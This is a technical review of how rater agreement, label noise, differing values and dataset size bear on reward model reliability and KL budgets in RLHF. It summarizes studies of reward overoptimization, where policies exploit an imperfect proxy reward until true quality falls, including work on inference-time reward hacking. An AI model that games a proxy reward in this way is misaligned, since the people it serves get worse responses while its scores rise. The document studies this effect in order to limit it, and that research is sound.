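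Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* with ten reward models, each trained on a version of the same dataset with a different share of labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 pairs, they optimized one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, then calculated the first policy's improvement as a fraction of the second's.

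The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for correlations of that size. More usefully, they found that proxies with nearly the same accuracy led to quite different policies. The gold score hardly fell under stronger best-of-n selection with one gold model, but with another it fell for almost every proxy, including some of similar accuracy. Independent normal noise can't explain that difference, because under such noise accuracy would determine the true gain from each point of proxy reward.

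The experiment also supports the critics' claim about high-scoring responses. The team built test sets from responses of different quality. Comparisons between mediocre and poor responses best predicted the outcome of best-of-n selection, while comparisons between excellent and mediocre responses best predicted the outcome of PPO, which pushed the policy further. A reward model's accuracy on typical responses therefore becomes less informative as optimization gets stronger, and the same presumably holds for agreement measured on typical responses.

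### Easy comparisons produce agreement

Raters agree most readily when one response is obviously better, so high agreement can be a sign that the comparisons were easy. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two examples from OpenAI's summarization data. All 22 votes on one pair of summaries went to the same summary, while the 22 votes on another pair, both reasonable summaries of a question about a road trip, split evenly. They argue that a developer who selects data for agreement will collect pairs with obvious differences, and that a reward model trained on these pairs will learn only superficial features of quality.

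They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced range, and a random sample. The table gives the rank correlation between each reward model's scores and expert ratings on SummEval.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
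| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The balanced set did best on coherence and relevance, which are harder to judge, and produced the most accurate reward model on held-out comparisons. Summaries from a small model trained against that reward model also had the most word overlap with human-written ones. The highest-agreement set did best on consistency.

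Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Gooding and Mansoor note that their random sample had nearly the same mix of agreement as the balanced set, yet the two differ by 0.34 on consistency. The table also doesn't show that superficial learning caused the highest-agreement set's weaker results, since the researchers didn't test which features the reward model trained on that set relied on.

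The argument still poses a problem for a reliability budget, because a developer could get a larger budget for a dimension by replacing close comparisons with obvious ones. Measured agreement would rise even though the raters were no more careful, and the reward model would learn less about the fine distinctions that matter most among good responses.

### What low agreement still rules out

Those who favor a limit can accept most of this, because the reliability ceiling lets them treat low agreement as a reason for caution without treating high agreement as a reason for trust. They can use agreement to set the maximum optimization pressure on each dimension, and use other tests to decide how much to apply. Those tests could include pairs of responses that differ only in format, and Shapira and colleagues' comparison of endorsements with corrections.

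The critics' own experiments support the cautious half of this rule. Gooding and Mansoor's lowest-agreement set produced the worst reward model on all four dimensions in the table. Wen and colleagues compared reward models that differed because of flipped labels, so the correlations they found are partly evidence that label noise harms the final policy. Choi and colleagues prove that averaging more raters increases A when rater errors are independent. Even their flawed reliability formula ranked human proxies almost perfectly. Its values had a correlation of 0.98 with the fitted values of A on both SummEval and WMT.

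Noisy ratings also make B, the quantity the critics prefer, harder to measure. When Choi and colleagues used two expert ratings per summary instead of one, the average error in B fell from 0.062 to 0.043. When they added noise as large as the spread of the experts' ratings, including B no longer improved the forecast. For crowd workers, half as much noise was enough to eliminate the improvement. A developer whose raters disagree a lot may therefore be unable to tell how soon the gain will level off, which is a reason to stop earlier.

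A reward model trained on enough labels can exceed the ceiling, which weakens this reply. The rule can also hold back optimization that would help. In SummEval's expert ratings, reliability is 0.47 for relevance and 0.73 for fluency, so the rule would limit optimization for relevance more, even though 0.10 nats of optimization improved both by about 0.2 points.

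## The case that disagreement reflects real differences in values

Two raters can disagree because one wants a short answer and the other a long one. Neither has made a mistake, and each might make the same choice again tomorrow. A reliability budget still counts their disagreement, like every split vote, as rater noise. If low agreement often means that people want different things, a developer who optimizes less on a contested dimension is deciding whose wishes to serve, perhaps without noticing.

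### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of split votes in two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each. For HelpSteer2 they used all the individual ratings, including those the published version leaves out. They called a pair diverging if raters preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

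The researchers read 100 pairs on which annotators disagreed from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of them then labeled the causes in 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to about 160%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
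| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes and that treating it as noise is a mistake. In one example, a user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response introduced the model as a server and the other displayed a command prompt. Both are fair readings of the underspecified prompt.

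The table supports a weaker conclusion. It shows what raters could reasonably have disagreed about, but not how many of them would give the same answer again. Its last row covers mistakes in the *responses*, which some raters missed or took less seriously than others, but no row covers mistakes by the raters themselves, such as clicking the wrong button. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a researcher who looks for a reason behind a split vote will usually find one, even if a rater's mistake caused the split.

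### Reward models take sides

The same team trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows each model's confidence, measured as the average probability it assigned to the response it scored higher, on pairs where no rater opposed the majority's choice and on diverging pairs.

| Training labels | MultiPref, agreed | MultiPref, diverging | HelpSteer2, agreed | HelpSteer2, diverging |
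|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79% | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Every rater's label | 67% | 66% | 72% | 68% |

The reward models gave contested pairs nearly as large a reward gap as uncontested ones. Training on every rater's label should shrink the gap where votes are split, but here it shrank the gap on all pairs, with little extra reduction on contested ones. Using a small reward gap to identify sharply divided pairs scored 0.44 to 0.49, slightly worse than chance (0.5). Reward models that also predict a variance or a distribution of ratings scored 0.55 to 0.65.

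AI judges behaved much like the reward models. On MultiPref, one declared a winner in 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of agreed ones.

### Asking the same rater twice

Ordinary agreement statistics compare different people, so they don't distinguish people who give inconsistent answers from people who answer consistently but disagree with each other. Retesting the same people distinguishes the two cases.

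Take one pair of responses, A and B. Let q be the probability that a particular rater picks A, m the average of q over all raters, and v its variance. Then

agreement between two raters = m² + (1 − m)²

agreement of a rater with themselves = m² + (1 − m)² + 2v

The difference between the two figures is 2v, so it measures how much people stably differ. The difference is zero if everyone has the same q. The formula assumes that raters neither remember their first answer nor change their minds. Remembering would inflate self-agreement, and changing their minds would lower it.

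Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey related results from voting theory. With only one comparison per rater, an indifferent population can't be distinguished from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell them apart.

Suppose raters agree with each other 60% of the time on both coherence and verbosity. On coherence, everyone would prefer the same response on reflection, but each rater picks the wrong one 28% of the time. On verbosity, 72% of people want the short response and 28% want the long one, and each person always gives the same answer. In both cases 72% of the labels favor one response, so a reward model learns the same reward gap of 0.96. If the same raters labeled the responses again, they would agree with their own earlier labels 60% of the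 time on coherence and 100% of the time on verbosity.

Suppose also that the reference policy gives each response half the time. The table shows how often people get the response they want after training at different values of β.

| β | Coherence, everyone | Verbosity, majority | Verbosity, minority | Verbosity, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 28% | 60% |
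| 0.5 | 87% | 87% | 13% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 98% | 2% | 71% |

A reliability budget treats the two dimensions alike. It might stop training at β = 1, after about 0.10 nats, when the developer would otherwise have continued to β = 0.25 and 0.59 nats. Everyone would then lose 26 points on coherence, provided the reward model has enough data to rank the responses correctly. On verbosity, the majority would lose 26 points and the minority would gain 26, leaving the average person worse off because the majority is larger.

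Collecting more labels per comparison makes judgments of coherence more accurate but exaggerates preferences about length. A majority vote of five raters picks the more coherent response 87% of the time, up from 72% for a single rater. If 72% of people prefer the shorter response, the same vote picks it 87% of the time, and a reward model trained on those votes will favor short answers more strongly than people do.

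### How much of the disagreement is stable

Few researchers run retests. *Consistency is Key* (2023) searched the main archive of computational linguistics, which has more than 80,000 papers, and found 56 that report how often raters agree with themselves. In its own experiment, 16 crowdworkers labeled 200 text items, then labeled them again two weeks later. Two of the four tasks, offensive language and sentiment, are supposedly subjective. The other two, judging whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) and whether a word refers to something (anaphora), supposedly have right answers. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the fraction of disagreement between raters that disappears when a rater is compared with themselves.

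| Task | Agreement between raters | Self-agreement | Stable share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |

Overall, less than a quarter of the disagreement was stable. This is evidence against the assumption that split votes mostly reflect values, although the study chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed and had only 16 participants. The largest stable share came from entailment, where values should hardly matter. People can be consistently wrong or consistently apply a different rule, so a high retest figure doesn't prove that a disagreement is legitimate. For example, if two groups of raters stably disagree about whether a calculation is correct, one group is mistaken.

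*Consistency is Key* proposes that low agreement between raters indicates subjectivity when each rater gives consistent answers on repeated items, and ambiguity or poor work when they do not. The researchers tried to validate this by having two experts label the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts often disagreed with each other, and their labels did not predict how the scheme classified an item.

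There is less evidence about preferences between chatbot responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that participants agreed with their own earlier judgments 68% of the time, which is about as often as different raters agree with each other in the classic RLHF datasets. If self-agreement were also 68% in those datasets, almost none of the disagreement between raters would be stable. But the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own questions, so the study has no measure of agreement between raters to compare with the 68%.

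*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) suggests that disagreement between raters can be stable. Its raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Agreement between them was low, with an alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form, yet every repeated rating was within one point of the original. This evidence is limited because the raters judged similarity rather than preference, and one point is a generous tolerance on a five-point scale. The share of disagreement that is stable probably varies a great deal between dimensions, so a developer would have to measure it for each.

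### Answers with no preference behind them

A critique from 2026 questions whether the labels record preferences in the first place. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), first circulated as *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, the authors draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. They distinguish four kinds of label:

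- a non-attitude, from a rater who has no preference but has to answer
- a constructed preference, which the rater makes up on the spot from whatever stands out
- a measurement artifact, such as a rating from someone who misread the task
- a genuine preference

One proposal is to discard or discount non-attitudes, redesign the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fix the tasks that produce artifacts. Only genuine preferences would then call for methods that represent several points of view.

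Ghafouri and colleagues draw their retest evidence from PRISM, a dataset in which some people rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. Of 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, they classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

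These proportions are weak evidence about labels in general, because the sample includes only large inconsistencies. The two biggest categories are also defined partly by content. An unstable rating counts as a non-attitude if it is of a greeting and as a constructed preference if it is of a controversial answer. The paper's finding that content strongly predicts the category is therefore close to circular.

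The best-known result concerns PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median level of inconsistency, then simulated votes by groups of five. They report that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. The consistent half also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The abstract describes this gap between the halves as the shift caused by filtering, but dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

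Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so "inconsistent" means that a rater's scores vary a lot among different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, relative to a random selection of prompts that the same person rated. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones will therefore look less consistent than someone who scores every prompt on the theme at 100. That could explain why the consistent raters were stricter. The filter may have removed people with a different standard of harm, whose disagreement is the kind the paper is meant to preserve.

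A separate test of wording is more convincing. For three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. One person scored instructions for overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 in one version and 0 in the other.

The critique partly supports a limit on optimization. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that where labels are non-attitudes, optimizing harder only fits the model more closely to measurement error. But they object to using agreement between raters to find those labels. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items instead. For 10,000 labels, repeating 5% would mean 500 repeats and add about $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. That would measure self-agreement to within about four points, easily enough to distinguish the two dimensions in the worked example.

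A retest still can't show whether raters interpret the instructions differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can be consistent while judging a different quality. Clearer instructions would remove that disagreement, but training a separate reward for each rater would preserve it.

### Ways to represent disagreement

One modest change keeps a single reward but makes it depend on the size of the majority. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, add a margin to the Bradley–Terry loss. If k of n judgments favor one response, the margin and the loss are

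m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.6 for an 8–2 vote and 0 for an even split, so the model must separate the two scores further when the vote is more lopsided. On 106 prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and estimates of how people would vote rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On 44 prompts with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The judgments that set the margins came from repeated samples of one language model, which may not vary in the way people's judgments do. A margin of zero leaves the ordinary loss unchanged, so the method doesn't narrow the gap between scores on contested pairs; it only widens the gap on pairs with more agreement.

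Another option is to learn a separate answer for each group. RE-PO and similar methods assume a single right answer, so in the verbosity example they would steadily lower the estimated reliability of everyone who wants long responses. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) instead assumes that each group has its own true label for every item, and that each rater either gives that label or ignores it, with a probability that varies by rater. In a test on simulated raters, with 80% in one group and 20% in the other, standard methods recovered fewer of the minority's labels as the groups disagreed more, while NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups. Its estimates of how careful each rater was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar method that assumes one right answer.

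NUTMEG separates carelessness from stable disagreement without a retest, but only if the developer knows which groups matter. Sparse data are also a problem, because with five labels per item, about a third of items would have no label from a group that makes up 20% of raters.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, use a separate reward model for each person. A language model discusses a few examples with the user, suggests possible reasons for the user's judgments, and raises other considerations. A second language model then uses the transcript to judge new cases. In two studies with 30 participants in total, the discussion improved accuracy by 9% to 12%. This approach accounts for constructed preferences by helping people form a view before recording it. It suits a personal assistant better than a model that has to behave the same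 way for everyone.

When one policy must serve everyone, the developer needs a rule for combining conflicting preferences, and ordinary training already contains one. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and no constraints on the scores, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative, which voting theorists call the Borda count. If the developer first reduces each pair to a majority label, the model ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule.

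Training on individual labels and training on majority labels can favor different responses. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Response A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so training on individual labels favors B, which nobody ranks last. But a majority prefers A to each of the other responses, so training on majority labels favors A, although 40% of raters rank it last. In this example, the seemingly routine step of cleaning the data by majority vote replaces a compromise with one faction's favorite.

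Newer methods don't necessarily protect minorities. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a head-to-head vote. If majorities prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, that policy mixes the three. If one response beats all the others, the policy always gives that response, so in the verbosity example the minority would never get a long answer. A developer who wants to protect the minority could instead maximize Nash welfare, the product of everyone's benefits. If a person's benefit is the chance of getting the response they want, this rule gives short answers 72% of the time and long ones 28%.

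### Whether holding back is neutral

Training at β = 1 produced the same 72–28 split in the example, which suggests a defense of the budget. Limited optimization can preserve both kinds of answer even when the developer doesn't know who prefers which. It also reduces the risk from not knowing how much people care. The labels show that more people want short answers, but if the minority cares more than 2.6 times as much, pushing toward short answers lowers total welfare. A developer who can't measure how much each group cares may reasonably consider restraint the fairer default.

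However, the match depends on the reference policy starting at 50–50, because weak optimization leaves its original leanings largely intact. If it gives short answers only 10% of the time, training at β = 1 raises this to just 23%, and nearly three-quarters of people usually get a longer answer than they want. If it starts at 90%, training at the same β gives the minority who prefer long answers what they want 4% of the time. These starting points come from the pretraining text and the examples written for early fine-tuning, neither of which was put to a vote. A budget on a contested dimension therefore favors whichever group the reference policy already suits.

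For some contested prompts, the policy can avoid choosing by asking the user what they meant. Current evaluations may discourage this. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts that their reward model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. In six cases, a model asked for clarification of an underspecified prompt, and its response lost in five of them.

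## Whether label noise or the amount of data sets the KL budget

A developer whose raters disagree can buy more labels. If rater noise averages out over many comparisons, low agreement only makes each comparison less informative, and the KL budget should depend on the amount of data used to train the reward model. If some of the damage remains no matter how many labels the developer buys, the budget should depend directly on rater agreement. With ten thousand noisy comparisons, the developer would keep the budget small in either case. With ten million, it could allow a larger budget only if the noise averages out.

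### Overoptimization without rater noise

Most research on this question builds on an OpenAI experiment in which the labels had no noise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

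The gold score rose, peaked and fell, and two equations described its path. If K is the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gain in gold score is

best-of-n: a√K − bK

reinforcement learning: a√K − b√K · log √K

where a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. The team chose the best-of-n equation using selections from up to 1,000 responses, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 responses, or about 10 nats.

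Setting the derivative of the gain to zero puts the best-of-n peak at K = a²/(4b²), where the gain is a²/(4b), and the reinforcement learning peak at K = e^(2a/b − 2). The position of each peak depends only on the ratio of a to b, while its height also depends on how large a and b are.

This matters for a budget because noise could lower the peak gain without changing the KL at which it occurs. With a = 1 and b = 0.2 in best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at 1.25, at 6.25 nats. If noise reduces a to 0.7 and leaves b alone, the peak moves to 3.1 nats and the gain falls to 0.61. If noise reduces both by 30%, the gain falls to 0.88 but the peak stays at 6.25 nats, so the developer would have no reason to stop sooner.

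Gao, Schulman and Hilton interpret a as reflecting how much of the optimization is wasted on noise. They attribute b mainly to the reward model's failures on responses unlike its training data. If so, rater noise should lower only a. The best-of-n equation then has the same form as the net benefit under Gaussian noise, and the best budget is again proportional to the reliability of the reward model's scores. But that reliability depends on both the raters and the amount of training data, so the interpretation doesn't establish whether label noise or the amount of data should set the budget.

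More data reduced overoptimization and raised the gold scores, although no clean equation related a and b to the size of the dataset. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through the same comparisons were no better than one, but four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward the policy earned at a given divergence, but not its gold score. The gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. The team warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, a KL budget can limit how far the policy moves but can't improve the gold score it reaches at a given divergence.

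A budget in nats also doesn't carry over between methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n selection, both to improve the responses and to overoptimize them. Policy size mattered much less, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise and fall in win rates for DPO and two related methods. The reinforcement-learning equation fitted these win rates, though a quadratic in √K fitted about equally well. Under loose KL constraints, win rates peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, so repeated exposure to the same labels can't explain the decline.

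### A joint law for data and divergence

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a September paper, propose an equation for the part that the OpenAI team couldn't describe, the effect of the amount of data. They start with a simple selection problem. There is a large stock of possible responses, whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The policy sees the labels on M comparisons and must pick a relevant response, while the reference policy picks without any information about quality. Whatever method the policy uses, its average gain over the reference policy satisfies

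gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Divergence sets the first limit. A policy that moves K nats away from an uninformed choice can gain at most σ√(2K), the same gain as in the Gaussian example with a perfectly reliable proxy.

The second comes from the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Because the qualities are independent, the labels give no information about any other response. Even given the exact quality of every compared response, a policy could do no better than pick the best of them, and the best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

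The two limits are equal when K = log(1 + 2pM). Beyond that divergence, a larger budget doesn't raise the ceiling, so Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows like the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If one response in a thousand is relevant to a prompt, 100,000 comparisons support a budget of 5.3 nats and a million support 7.6, but the ceiling on the gain rises only from 3.3 to 3.9 standard deviations. Once pM is large, each tenfold increase in data adds about log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the budget.

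The figure of 2.3 nats may be too high. To show that a policy can come close to the ceiling, the paper constructs a dataset that compares every pair of √(2M) responses once. This reveals their full order, but it covers far fewer than 2M responses, and the guaranteed gain stops growing at about log(p√(2M)). Ten times the data then adds only 1.15 nats. The theory does not determine where the right budget lies between these two figures.

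The construction also doesn't produce a downturn in true reward. Its proxy is each response's expected quality given the labels, so a policy that earns more proxy reward must earn more true reward on average. Exceeding the budget brings no benefit there, but it does no harm. The warning that a larger budget risks overoptimization comes from experiments, where reward models make errors that the construction leaves out.

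### What noise changes in the theory

The ceiling is the same for noisy and clean labels, but this is weak evidence that noise is harmless, because the proof doesn't depend on how accurate the labels are. The same ceiling would hold if raters chose at random, even though the real gain would then be zero.

The lower bound is more informative. It assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that each response is scored by the share of its comparisons that it wins. With 300,000 comparisons, the construction compares each of 774 responses with the 773 others, so most of the noise in each score cancels. Noise lowers a constant in the bound for finite datasets, but at any fixed noise level, the loss from choosing the highest-scoring response instead of the best one approaches zero as the dataset grows.

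The theorem gives only a loose bound on how quickly that limit arrives. When the noise scale equals the standard deviation of true quality, the paper's bound on the loss doesn't fall below one standard deviation until there are roughly 10⁷⁰ comparisons. The real loss would be far smaller, since the proof uses crude inequalities. A developer therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether 100,000 noisy comparisons are enough for the noise to stop mattering.

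### The experiment and its noisy labels

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and split them into 300 pairs per prompt. They trained each proxy on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used it to select the best of n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (a KL divergence of 8.0 nats). They recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached at any n.

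For the smallest proxy, the theory's equation, a + b√(log M), explained 99.2% of the variance in these peak scores across ten dataset sizes. A straight line in log M explained 99.0%, one in √M explained 80.3%, and one in M explained 57.1%. The √(log M) and log M curves have nearly the same shape over this range of M, so the smallest proxy's results can't distinguish them. For the 4-billion-parameter proxy, a statistical test favored √(log M) over log M. The results were similar when the team reweighted the pool of responses in proportion to e^(r/β), which imitates ideal reinforcement learning.

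For the noisy version, they drew each label from the Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always preferring the higher score. This changed 33.6% of the labels. If the reward gaps are roughly normally distributed, two raters who labeled this way would agree on about 58% of pairs, compared with 73% for InstructGPT's raters and 63% for the raters of Anthropic's early data.

The same equation still fitted with noisy labels, but slightly less well. In best-of-n selection, it explained 95.1% of the variance for the smallest proxy and 96.3% for the middle one, compared with 99.2% and 98.9% for clean labels. The abstract's range of 97% to 99% leaves out the noisy runs. The team suspects that more comparisons would average out the noise and make the pattern cleaner.

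This is good evidence that more data keeps helping even when a third of the labels are wrong, but it doesn't show that noise did little damage. Each fit has its own intercept and slope, so the noisy curve could lie well below the clean one and still fit the equation perfectly. The paper plots the curves but doesn't report how far noise lowered the peak or shifted the divergence at which it occurs, and it never fits an equation to that divergence. The rule that K should grow like log M is about that divergence, so the experiment supports the rule only indirectly, through the height of the peak.

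Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts, because every additional 300 comparisons came with a new prompt. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. A developer who asks three more raters about the same pairs would quadruple the number of labels without adding any variety, and might gain less than the equation predicts.

### Treating noise as missing data

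The analysis of random label flips suggests how to include noise in the joint law. If raters flip a share e of the labels, a dataset of M comparisons is equivalent to roughly M(1 − 2e)² clean ones. Replacing M with this number in the logarithmic rule changes the budget by 2 log(1 − 2e), a reduction that doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. The table gives the resulting budget in nats, relative to the budget for 10,000 clean comparisons.

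| Comparisons | No flips | 16% flips | 25% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −3.2 |
| 100,000 | +2.3 | +1.5 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | +4.6 | +3.8 | +3.2 | +1.4 |

So even if the data view is right, agreement still affects the budget. Low agreement would subtract from the budget, and a developer could offset that by collecting more labels. If the budget were instead proportional to reliability, low agreement would multiply it by a smaller factor.

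HelpSteer2 has as many labels for coherence as for correctness, so a rule based only on the number of labels would give both the same KL budget. But with single ratings at the final kappas, coherence needs about five times as many labels as correctness to reach the same error relative to the spread of true scores. The logarithmic rule would therefore give coherence 1.6 nats less than correctness, while a budget proportional to reliability would give it 46% less. These two rules nearly agree if correctness gets 3.5 nats, but if correctness gets 10, coherence gets 8.4 under the logarithmic rule and 5.4 under the proportional one.

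### Whether reward models average out noise

The conversion assumes that noise only slows learning. Some statistical results support this. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that if flips are independent of the responses' features, and those features are normally distributed, plain DPO still learns the correct relative weight of each feature. Methods that correct for noise can then improve only the scale and calibration of the reward. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), reward models largely kept their accuracy when 30% of the labels were flipped, and the noise mainly affected how confident their predictions were.

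However, accuracy on ordinary comparisons is a poor guide to what happens under strong optimization, and one set of results points the other way. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studied simulated control tasks, such as moving a robot arm to a target. When labels were noisy, more comparisons seemed to make the results worse. On the behavior in the training data, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean labels, but on the behavior that optimization produced, they were further from it. If language models behave like this, noise raises b as well as lowering a, and a developer who checks the reward model on held-out comparisons will miss the problem. But small control tasks differ greatly from language models, and the larger datasets that Aouad and colleagues tested helped.

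Raters also disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes. A large dataset may therefore contain plenty of information about easy prompts but little about hard ones, so a KL budget based on the total number of comparisons would be too large for the hard ones.

### Experiments that vary the noise

In the language-model experiments that come closest to answering the question, noise caused overoptimization. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used language models as simulated raters for 10,000 instructions and compared label flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%. They identified label noise as the main cause of overoptimization in their setup, and 25% was the lowest of these rates that produced it. A simulated rater built from a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often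 as people agreed with each other (66%), but its labels were too consistent to reproduce the overoptimization that occurs with human labels.

This looks like support for a budget based on agreement, but a shortage of data could also explain it. Under the conversion above, 10,000 comparisons with 25% flips are equivalent to about 2,500 clean ones, not far above the 2,000 that the OpenAI team's reward models needed to do noticeably better than chance. The models differ too much for this similarity to mean much, but an experiment with one dataset size can't separate the effect of label noise from the effect of having too little data.

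Coste and colleagues varied both the flip rate and the amount of data in their work on ensembles, but they compared dataset sizes using the final gold score after a fixed amount of optimization. That score doesn't separate the height of the peak score from how far past the peak the policy had gone.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) came closer to answering this question in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They trained reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 comparisons, with either none or 25% of the labels flipped, and repeated each combination with four random seeds. They then applied best-of-n selection to 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. Overoptimization was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less data. Both sides of the debate would predict that, and the paper shows the positions of the peaks only in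 plots.

Some individual runs don't fit either rule. In some, the true reward fell as soon as selection began, so the best budget was zero. In others, it fell or stayed flat at first and then rose at large n. Khalaf and colleagues suggest, only as a possible explanation, that errors may appear early when a reward model is trained on a large dataset. More data would then make the peak come sooner, which is the opposite of the logarithmic rule.

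They also state a theorem that the true reward under best-of-n selection has at most one turning point. As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose a response at percentile u of the proxy reward has true quality u − u¹⁰ + 0.2u¹⁰⁰. The average true quality then peaks at n = 3, falls until n is about 170, and rises again. A researcher who stops an experiment at the first decline could therefore misjudge the curve.

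### Locating the peak

To settle the question, researchers would need to vary the flip rate and the number of comparisons together and record the divergence at which the gold score peaks. If noise is equivalent to missing data, the gold score should peak at about the same divergence with 80,000 comparisons and 25% flips as with 20,000 clean comparisons. If noise does harm that more data can't undo, the score should peak at a lower divergence with the noisy labels, and the gap should persist with larger datasets. Khalaf and colleagues have trained reward models on both of these datasets, and Aouad and colleagues have curves for noisy and clean labels at matching sizes, so reanalyzing existing runs may be enough for a first answer.

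Best-of-n selection may not apply enough optimization pressure to fully answer this question, because Coste and colleagues found that it rarely led to a decline within about 8 nats when labels were clean. The same comparison would also have to include reinforcement learning. The joint law has not yet been tested there, because Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing responses but did not train a policy.

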